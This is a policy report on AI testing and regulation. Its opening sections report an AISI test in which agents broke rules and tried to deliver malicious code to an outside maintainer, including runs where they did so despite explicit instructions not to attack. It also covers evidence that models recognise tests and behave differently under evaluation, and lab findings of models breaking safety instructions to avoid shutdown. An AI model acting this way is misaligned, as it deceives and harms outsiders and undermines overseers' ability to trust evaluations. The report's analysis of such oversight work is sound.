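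The behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. AISI had no monitoring designed to track the test in real time. Its staff had judged open internet access acceptable for weaker models and, by their own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. In some runs they had also set up the task wrongly, so that going beyond the rules appeared to be the only way for the agent to succeed. That error explains part of the behaviour, but agents did similar things in runs where the task was set up correctly.

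AISI told the people affected and GitHub, which hosted the project, and published its account on 4 August. The Record reported that AISI also began scanning about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour. Staff must now justify internet access each time, and AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test. Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents of its own, including one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python code.

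### Who answers for harm done by a test

The maintainer refused the code, so nobody has had to decide who would have been liable if thousands of users had installed it. AISI chose the task, opened the internet connection and asked for the filters to be off. Anthropic trained a model that would deceive strangers to finish an exercise. Both contributed, but AISI should probably bear primary responsibility because it controlled the conditions and could have prevented the attack with precautions it has since adopted.

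In practice, responsibility falls to the British government. Ministers answer to Parliament for their departments, and people can sue a department for negligence. A claimant would have to show that AISI owed her a duty of care and that better precautions would have prevented her loss. AISI's admission about internet access would help her prove the point about precautions. If she lived abroad and sued there, her courts might be unable to hear a case against a foreign state. Developers and testers can agree to share such costs between themselves, but the detailed terms of their agreements are not public, and third parties would have no say in them.

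Drug trials offer a better example, because a company that tests a new drug on people in Britain must arrange insurance or indemnity before the trial starts. No government appears to require the same of people who test AI models with the safeguards off. Such a rule would be easiest to adopt now, while no victim is waiting for compensation.

AISI also investigated its own accident, whereas in American aviation a separate agency would have done so. AISI has published much that embarrasses it and is sharing the records with METR, the non-profit that measures task lengths, for an independent review. But these steps were voluntary, and another government's testers might not take them.

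### Short windows, goodwill and secrecy

Testers can run an existing test within thirty days, but they can seldom develop a new one in that time. AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy test, while a typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra on it took less than a day. To use a short testing window well, testers need to have their tests ready before they receive the model, including tests for abilities that no model has yet shown.

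Rare behaviour is harder still. The most serious attack in July occurred in one of Mythos 5's 43 runs. If that was its true rate, testers who ran the model ten times would have missed it about 79% of the time:

(1 − 1/43)¹⁰ ≈ 0.79

The testers would have needed about 130 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once. At the same rate, a company whose customers start a million long tasks a day would see it within minutes if it was monitoring for it. The rate in ordinary use may be far lower, since customers use models with the filters on and mostly give them easier work. Even so, not seeing the behavior in a few dozen runs is weak evidence about a model that millions of people will use.

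Voluntary testing may also miss the models that need it most, because a developer with careful staff and a good model has little to lose from inviting testers in, while a careless one has good reason to decline. The EU can evaluate a general-purpose model whether or not the developer agrees, and companies that signed the White House Accord are due to hire private auditors. AISI depends on developers' goodwill because it has no legal right to test and no contract that a company would be afraid to break.

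Secrecy limits who can use the results. If the NSA's director decides that a new model is covered, the developer and the chosen partners learn that it is exceptionally good at hacking, but a bank regulator in Nairobi, whose banks run much the same software, does not. Publishing the test method could help attackers, but a government can publish the result without it. AISI did this with Zero Energy, reporting the number of successful runs, their cost and the test's weaknesses without explaining how to break in.

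Conner also asks whether the American framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 after the framework was finished, so any such ban cannot be total. If the United States imposed a ban, Britain's institute would lose most of its value, and the other members of the network would lose the results it publishes.

### Models that notice tests

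AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, testers learn little about how it usually behaves.

Suppose a model identifies 96% of its test runs as likely tests and never misbehaves in those. In the other 4% it misbehaves half the time, so testers will see misbehaviour in 2% of all test runs. If the model never identifies ordinary use as a likely test, it will misbehave in 50% of ordinary runs.

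The second and third of those assumptions are invented, and nobody knows the real figures. AISI's follow-up to the July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), looked at a closely related problem. It tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
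|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 look far safer, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic had fixed the problem or the newer models had recognised what the testers were looking for. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the later models did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra's result is uncertain for another reason. In 89% of runs, its reasoning included a statement that the results it was getting were fabricated, and a model that thinks a network is fake may attack it more freely than it would a real one.

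Asking a model what it would do doesn't solve this. The researchers also went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its code in July and added evidence, in up to 16 places, that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16 additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone, but it still attacked in every run. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

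Testers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and some can also look for these signs in its internal activity. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 and found that awareness of being tested influenced a real choice in 43% of its audits, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. This measure is stricter than AISI's, which counts a model just raising the possibility of a test. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers cannot correct the scores for it. Written reasoning may also become less useful to testers. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some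 faster than AISI had expected.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better than it would in real use. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI had expected the reverse. It also found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were still good for comparing models. A regulator could reasonably act on a finding that a new model attacks outsiders more often than the last one did, but a rule that allowed release whenever the measured rate was below 1% would be much harder to defend.

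## Giving governments a shared account of the evidence

Ministers know from AISI's tests that GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated network in all 12 runs. A minister deciding how much to spend on hospital security also needs to know how that result compares with attacks on real networks, how soon criminals will have similar models, and where researchers disagree. A scientific panel collects the studies on these questions, judges their quality and reports how certain the answers are.

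A government that read only one study of AI's effect on jobs, for example, could badly misjudge the problem. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15%, in relative terms, in the occupations most exposed to AI. Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel took the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions, and it listed the labour market among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

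The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988, attaches probabilities to terms such as "likely". In 2001 it judged it "likely", meaning at least a 66% chance, that greenhouse gases had caused most of the previous 50 years' warming. In 2007 it raised this to "very likely", or more than 90%, and in 2021 it called human influence on warming "unequivocal". The UN's AI panel mostly writes "may" and "likely" without such a scale, so two ministers can read the same sentence and form different ideas of the risk.

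### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly set the panel's rules in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest before and during their appointment. They produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. Their mandate excludes military AI. They work only from existing research and cannot make a company hand over documents.

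They worked quickly. The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Besides its central warning about safeguards, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that:

- More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but adoption in poorer countries lags far behind that in richer ones.
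- The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.
- Nobody can guarantee that an AI agent will obey its instructions, and in laboratory tests models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
- Of the claims made by models tuned to persuade, 15–40% were probably misinformation, and the false claims persuaded people as well as the true ones.

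Some of the findings concern the conditions in which a model is used. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and it saved patients' sight because a care network already existed to treat them. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". An American laboratory testing its model in English would miss that mistake, which is one argument for choosing experts from every region.

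The panel also reported gaps in the evidence. Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make dangerous biological agents, but the panel considers the extent of the risk poorly understood. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to companies' ethics codes, and found little evidence on whether they work. A government that copies another country's AI law therefore has little basis for predicting its effects.

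The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face that the brief examines. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it sets out options from fields such as aviation without recommending any. The panel released it unedited and plans to update it. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027.

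### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is older and covers only general-purpose AI. Governments at the Bletchley summit asked for it in November 2023, and Britain chose Yoshua Bengio as chair. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. The second came out on 3 February 2026, in time for that month's summit in New Delhi, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

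More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the second edition of the report. The UN, the EU, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and 29 countries each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts kept full discretion over the text. AISI provides the secretariat.

The report has to describe disagreement as well as agreement. On loss of control, the 2025 edition recorded that some experts thought it implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention, according to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. This summary is honest, but a minister could use it to support almost any policy. Bengio, asked in New Delhi what had changed by 2026, pointed to agents that work for long periods with access to credentials and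 the internet, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's preliminary report cites the safety report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma. Governments should therefore not treat the two reports as independent assessments when they agree.

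### The EU's panel and its alerts

The European Commission's scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict, and advises a regulator that can act on what it finds. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must set out the facts and its reasons. The Commission then informs the AI Board, where the member states sit. It may use its powers to demand documents or evaluate the model, but it is not required to.

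If the panel needs information from a developer for its own work, it can ask the Commission to request it. The UN panel has no similar way to obtain unpublished evidence.

There is no public sign that the EU panel has issued an alert. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents, and that the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, met the AI Act's other advisory bodies in November to discuss working together. The Commission can ask companies such questions without an alert. An alert would probably matter most when officials were reluctant to act, because they would find it harder to justify ignoring a reasoned warning from their own experts.

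| Body | Who appoints | Who approves the text | How often | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The panel | Yearly, plus briefs | Discussion at the Global Dialogue |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | The chair and expert authors | Two full editions, a year apart | Discussion at summits |
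| EU panel | European Commission | The panel | When it issues an alert or the AI Office wants advice | The Commission may investigate a model |
| IPCC | Its elected scientific leaders choose authors, mostly from governments' nominees | Governments approve the summaries | Every six to seven years | Evidence for climate negotiations |

### What government approval did for climate science

The IPCC gives governments much more say over its reports than any of the AI bodies do. Scientists assess the evidence and write the reports, while governments help choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Government delegates must reach consensus on each line of the summary, but the scientists can refuse wording that the underlying chapters do not support.

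This procedure makes it awkward for a government to dispute a finding later, because its own delegates accepted the sentence that states it. Climate negotiators still argue over who should cut emissions and who should pay, but they can usually start from an agreed account of the warming.

Approval also gives governments a chance to remove what they dislike. In April 2014, delegates cut charts of emissions by countries' income level from a summary, though the material stayed in the full report. Governments may not stand by a summary even after approving it. They approved one on 1.5°C of warming in October 2018, and two months later Kuwait, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States stopped a UN climate conference from formally "welcoming" the report. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

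A cycle of six or seven years would be far too slow for AI. Even at the slower estimate of a doubling every seven months, the length of the tasks that models can complete would grow more than a thousandfold in six years. An annual report also goes out of date quickly. AISI published its Zero Energy results five months after the UN panel's preliminary report, so anyone relying on the report alone would already have an outdated idea of what models can do to a company network.

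Long review cycles allow more checking. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the UN panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Short briefs are still better for topics like hacking or a new kind of AI agent, because a careful answer that comes two years late is of little use. Evidence on employment or children's development accumulates more slowly, so the panel could take longer to review it.

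### Keeping assessment apart from decision

Experts who cannot set policy have less reason to slant their findings toward a policy they want, and readers have less reason to suspect them of it. At the panel's first meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres contrasted its scientific role with the policy-oriented work of an earlier UN advisory body, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

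A modest mandate also attracts more governments. The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, although its members disagree about much of AI policy, including open weights and export controls. A body with the power to recommend limits on either would probably have split them.

The strongest reason for the separation is that no government can veto a finding. The findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are not subject to UN review or approval, according to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The September brief concerned serious failures at a leading American company. Under the IPCC's consensus rule, the US government could have delayed a summary of that brief for months, and the Chinese government could do the same to a brief about a Chinese model.

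Governments keep some control over the panel itself. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate during the session that begins in September 2027, before the members' terms end in February 2029. The resolution also leaves much of the panel's funding to voluntary contributions. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund supported the preliminary report.

The drawback of this independence is that nobody has to act on the panel's findings or even reply to them. By contrast, the FAA must answer the accident investigators' recommendations in writing. On the day the panel published its September brief, Guterres endorsed it and 22 countries called for AI to remain under human control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. But diplomats must have started on that declaration before the brief appeared, so it is weak evidence of the panel's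 influence. Governments could fix part of this problem with little effort by promising to answer each annual report within six months. They would state which findings they dispute and what they intend to do about the rest, without having to accept anyone else's policy.

Under the UN resolution, the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will consult governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. These consultations may partly substitute for IPCC-style approval sessions, since governments can bargain over what to do about the evidence without editing it. This seems better for AI than line-by-line approval, provided that the consultations deal with the panel's findings.

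Science can never be fully separated from policy, because experts have to decide what to study and what to call a benefit. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that such choices are political even when the language is scientific. He notes that the UN panel warns that a few companies hold too much power over AI, but treats countries' exclusion from the AI economy as the problem and proposes attracting private investment. A country could follow that advice, build its own data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's cloud and OpenAI's models.

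McNeil is right that the panel's "balanced" approach involves value judgments. But the panel does acknowledge the danger of dependence, and his complaint that it fails to recommend structural reforms is an objection to its mandate. The panel could address more of his criticism by stating its assumptions openly. For example, it could compare how much wider access to foreign models would help a country's clinics with how much it would reduce the country's independence.

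### American opposition and other objections

The United States forced a recorded vote when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026. Its representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, Newsday reported.

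The United States also objected to ceding authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel's members, according to Inquirer Plus. The first objection is weak against this panel, which has no authority, but it makes more sense as a worry about what the UN might later build on the panel's findings. Guterres replied to the second that the 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review by three UN bodies. All three belong to the organisation whose choice was in dispute, so publishing the reasons for the selection would have been a stronger answer.

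Ukraine abstained because, by its account, the Russian nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Members promise not to take instructions from any government, and the resolution requires them to disclose their interests, but disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it.

Industry ties raise a similar problem. Four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Excluding them would remove an obvious source of bias, but the panel would also lose some of the few people who know how companies build these systems. It could instead keep them and have other members write the passages that affect those companies.

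The membership rules also limit how much frontier expertise the panel can have. American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable models of 2025, but American and Chinese nationals hold only four of the panel's 40 seats. Some members of other nationalities work in the American industry, so the gap in knowledge is smaller than those figures suggest. The panel also covers child safety, education and human rights, where specialists in training large models would be little help. It can consult outsiders informally, and Guterres has urged experts at frontier companies and safety institutes to engage with it.

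Britain supported the appointments but asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling differences of opinion. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the resolution had left such matters open because governments could not agree on them. The preliminary report carries a general notice that it represents "broad consensus" and that no member is expected to endorse every point. Readers cannot tell from this notice how many members doubted a particular finding.

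American opposition could do more damage by limiting the panel's evidence than by challenging its legitimacy. American companies and agencies hold much of the unpublished evidence about frontier models. The panel could use disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and an independent investigation by METR for its September brief. If American companies became less willing to publish such material, the panel would have to tell governments that it was less sure of its conclusions, no matter how many of them had voted for the panel.

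## Requiring companies to act by law

The UN's scientific panel can warn that safeguards are falling behind, but it cannot make a company improve them. The EU, China, South Korea and several American states have laws that, at least on paper, let officials require improvements. Useful points of comparison are who must assess the risk, who checks the assessment, who can stop a model and how much a company pays for breaking the rules.

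| Law | Who must assess the risk | Who checks | Who can stop a model | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | The developer | The AI Office | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's rules on public generative AI services | The company offering the service | The Cyberspace Administration, before launch | The Cyberspace Administration | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) under the Cybersecurity Law |
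| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The developer | The Ministry of Science and ICT | The ministry can order a company to stop a violation | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The state receives summaries; the attorney general can sue | No official has an express power | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No official has an express power | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

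All five laws require companies to assess their own products. Only China requires companies to register a product with officials before launching it, and only the EU's fines are large enough to be significant to a leading developer.

### What the EU asks of developers

The AI Act does not specify how the developer of a model with systemic risk should evaluate it, reduce the risks or keep it secure. Independent experts set out the details in a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, a company first writes a framework stating how much risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches that level. It then tests the model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and sends the AI Office a report explaining its reasoning around the time of release.

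In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, stresses that developers must evaluate advanced models before putting them on the EU market. But unlike an aircraft maker, which has to wait for a certificate, an AI developer can file its report and start selling without anyone's approval.

The code is voluntary. It had 29 signatories in February 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's X signed only the safety chapter and Meta did not sign at all. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show in some other way that they meet them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*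 (Christoph, 2026) says they can also expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information. The Commission has promised to focus its monitoring of signatories on whether they follow the code. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, thinks this lighter monitoring makes complaints from outsiders more important.

Some companies' frameworks also allow for relaxing safeguards if a rival releases an unsafe model, on the reasoning that one more unsafe model adds little to the danger. If the AI Office accepted that reasoning freely, the least careful developer would set the standard for everybody. In July, the Office told signatories that they could rely on such a clause only in exceptional circumstances and with evidence, according to Maiziere (2026) in *Dispatch from Brussels*.

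### The AI Office's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, mainly through the AI Office. Its officials can take steps of increasing severity:

1. They talk to the developer. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, officials describe such "technical compliance dialogues" as their first tool of choice.
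2. They formally request documents or other information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and the developer has to answer.
3. They evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it. They can demand access through the developer's programming interface and can ask for source code.
4. They order the developer to meet its duties or to reduce a serious risk.
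5. They order it to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Before the third and fourth steps, the developer may get another chance to talk with the Commission. If it offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter, as it does in competition cases. Christoph thinks this could produce results without years of litigation. But the Commission could also accept vague promises, and developers would soon learn that these were enough.

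The Commission can impose a fine without going through every step. The Future of Life Institute lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request properly, refusing access for an evaluation, and disobeying an order. Christoph says fines for refusing information or access are capped at 1% of turnover, but both the institute and Mondaq read the Act as allowing up to 3% for these violations too. The alternative cap of €15 million is higher than 3% of turnover only for companies with turnover below €500 million. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

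The right to demand access changed the Commission's position considerably. By May 2026 it had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without being able to test the model, while Britain's AI Security Institute already had access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. From August, companies had to give the Commission access where necessary, as Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament, Agence Europe reported.

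Officials also need the skill to use that access. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even with all of them, the Office would have fewer people on model safety than the British institute. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and campaign group, wants the Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That seems the best use of such a small team.

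The Commission's record under another law, the Digital Services Act, suggests how long a case might take. It opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers in 2023, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. It first fined X in December 2025, about two years after opening the case. An AI developer would have replaced its model several times by then. The Commission should therefore be more willing to order changes to a model early and decide on fines later.

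### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported the requests on 26 August, with confirmation from a Commission spokesman. Virkkunen posted about them that weekend, and the Commission discussed them with the press on 1 September, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The later dates probably come from those two announcements.

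The AI Office sent one set of requests, about safety, to selected developers of advanced models. It asked how they protected their models from theft, by people or by other AI systems, and how they secured the buildings and machines. It also asked what access outside evaluators got and whether the developers followed the evaluators' recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Virkkunen said some developers got no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

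The AI Office sent another set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined the informal talks. It asked them for the summary and for an account of how they respected copyright. This is a reasonable place to start, because officials can check a company's website for the summary. But most of these companies probably pose little risk of catastrophe, so the number contacted is weak evidence of how closely the AI Office is watching the developers of the most advanced models.

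The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but a developer that ignores one or answers misleadingly risks a fine. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that by early November the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers. The Commission had by then asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents. It has not announced a compulsory evaluation, a corrective order or a fine against a model developer.

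### Who enforces the rest of the AI Act

The AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It also supervises a product built on one of those models if the same company made both, or if the product is part of a very large online platform or search engine. In those cases it can inspect premises and interview people, Mondaq reports. National authorities supervise most other products, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

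Suppose a Portuguese start-up uses an American model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells the tool to a bank in Lisbon. If the tool rejects women unfairly, the Portuguese authority would investigate the start-up. It may find that the model is the cause but know very little about it. The authority can then ask the AI Office for information or ask the Commission to use its powers against the American developer. The start-up, which has technical documents that ordinary users never see, can also complain directly to the AI Office.

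For now, that authority would have little to enforce, because the rules for high-risk uses start only in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers delayed them because the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. Once the rules apply, national authorities will check high-risk systems mainly after they are on the market, by requesting documents, evaluating systems and imposing fines (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Until then, a rejected applicant must rely on older discrimination and data protection law, although Virkkunen's officials can already question OpenAI about its model. The European Commission also warns that enforcement depends on member states designating and funding competent authorities.

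### China

Chinese officials have the clearest power to stop a product before launch, because companies must register generative AI services before offering them to the public. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration examines the application first, and the national office makes the final decision. A company that builds an app on a model somebody else has registered goes through a lighter procedure. By the end of 2024 the agency had registered 302 services.

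The agency publishes the names of services that pass, but not which ones fail or why they failed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it ever rejects a model for being dangerous rather than for being politically unreliable or badly documented.

Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, with a visible notice where people might be misled and a hidden marker in the file. Social media platforms must look for the marker and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated. The EU began requiring similar labels in August 2026.

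China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and mentions AI for the first time. The new article provides for state support for research and computing power and for better monitoring of risks, but it places no specific duty on developers. The amendment's higher fines probably matter more. A company can now be fined up to 10 million yuan if its security failures have especially serious consequences, such as disabling critical infrastructure. China has no published equivalent of the EU's duties for models with systemic risk, though regulators are drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents.

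Enforcement has been frequent and mostly about content. In the first stage of a campaign that began in April 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China took action against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 items. It targeted unregistered services, apps that fake people's faces or voices, and missing labels. An agency that can deal with thousands of products in a few months could act quickly against a dangerous model if it chose to.

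### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling accidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Companies must also tell people when a product or service uses generative AI, and those in high-impact fields such as lending have further duties.

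The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order a company to stop or correct it. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won, which a leading developer earns in seconds or minutes. The grace period also rules out most fines for now. Korean companies that depend on the ministry's goodwill and public contracts will probably comply anyway. A foreign company with few interests in Korea has much less reason to comply, so the ministry can influence it mainly through publicity.

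### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to describe any part that outside evaluators played in their risk assessments. It also bars developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers. That protection matters because the state has no routine way to examine models. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks these rules.

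New York's law will add a specialist office in the Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish a report each year. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The amended law drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines by 90%. A developer will be able to release a model that its own published assessment describes as dangerous, provided that its own framework allows this.

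The federal government has tried to override such state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order in which he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that burden AI development. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's remains in force. According to Uuk, Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 partly because voters were worried about AI. That makes Congress less likely to remove the state rules without replacing them with federal duties.

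### What breaking the rules costs

*Illustration 4: skipping a test.* A developer has worldwide turnover of €20 billion. Its new model needs two more months of safety testing, and each month of delay would cost €100 million in profit, so the company would gain €200 million by skipping the tests.

The EU's maximum fine would be 3% of €20 billion, or €600 million. On cost alone, the company should do the tests if it thinks the chance of getting caught and paying the maximum is above one in three. Neither California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation nor South Korea's fine would change the decision, even if the company were certain to pay it.

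A regulator with the power to stop a product does not have to prove in court how blameworthy the company was. If Chinese officials keep a service off the market for three months because the company skipped the tests, the company loses €300 million and gains nothing from skipping them. But suspension also hurts every customer who relies on the service, and a regulator may hesitate to suspend a model that hospitals have built into their work.

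Companies also care about their reputation, their staff and the lawsuits that would follow a disaster. California's publication rules rely mostly on these concerns, since a company's broken public promise is good evidence in a lawsuit against it.

### Reaching companies abroad

EU officials can set conditions on selling to Europeans, even though they cannot search an office in San Francisco. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are. Most foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU to receive and answer requests. South Korea also requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a domestic representative, and the Cyberspace Administration of China can have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules.

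A strict law in one large market often influences what a company does elsewhere. A company may find it cheaper to follow the strict rule everywhere than to make two versions of its product, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". The effect should be strong for safety testing. If a developer tests its model for the EU's AI Office and finds that it can break into company networks, the developer also knows this about the version it sells in Brazil. The effect is weaker for safeguards, which a company can switch on only in some countries.

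A developer can also avoid a country's or region's law by not offering its models there. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models that handled images as well as text in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. If a leading developer withheld a model from the EU, Europeans would lose access to a useful tool and the AI Office would lose its power over the company. Chinese law already has little power over OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not offer their services in China.

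Another country's government may also retaliate. Soares reports that after the Commission announced in July 2026 that it would fine Google €890 million under its competition rules for digital markets, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". EU countries exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. An extra tariff of one percentage point on that trade would cost about €5 billion a year, more than eight times the largest fine the Commission could impose on the developer in the illustration. Officials who enforce the AI Act against an American company therefore have to consider the possible harm to European exporters, such as carmakers and wine producers. They can make retaliation less likely by starting with information requests and evaluations, which are harder than a fine to portray as an attack on American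 business.

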